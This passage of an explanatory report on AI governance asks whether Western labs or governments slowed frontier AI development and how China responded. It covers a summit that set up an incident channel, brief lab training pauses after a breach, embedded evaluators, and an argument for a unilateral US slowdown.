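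The forecasts of a narrow result were right. The September summit confirmed the AI dialogue and produced an agreement on an incident channel, with no announced discussion of pacing. Roughly the same outcome could be expected whether the two governments were uninterested in slowing down or might be interested but did not trust each other, so it does not show which is true of China.

### Did anyone in the West slow down?

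OpenAI briefly paused training after the Hugging Face breach, and the Center for American Progress reports that Anthropic also paused in July, before both largely restarted. No Western government required or extended these pauses.

Chinese companies kept releasing models that summer, but this gives critics of a unilateral pause only a very weak example of China carrying on while Americans stopped. The American pauses were short, and nobody asked Chinese developers to match them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 six days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but it had finished training the model before then, so the release is almost no evidence of whether Chinese training slowed.

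The clearest Western step since then has been toward more inspection. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's November essay, and a White House accord has recommended similar measures to the rest of the industry. The nearest Chinese parallel is ByteDance's October promise to work more with outside evaluators, but ByteDance gave the growing power of its own models as the reason. More inspection could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but it does not itself slow development, so Chinese companies have not yet had a sustained Western slowdown to match or exploit.

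Some advocates of a slowdown would not wait for China to match it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. The United States could start alone, without relying on Chinese goodwill, and then try to bring other countries in. This plan works only if Chinese progress depends heavily on new American models.
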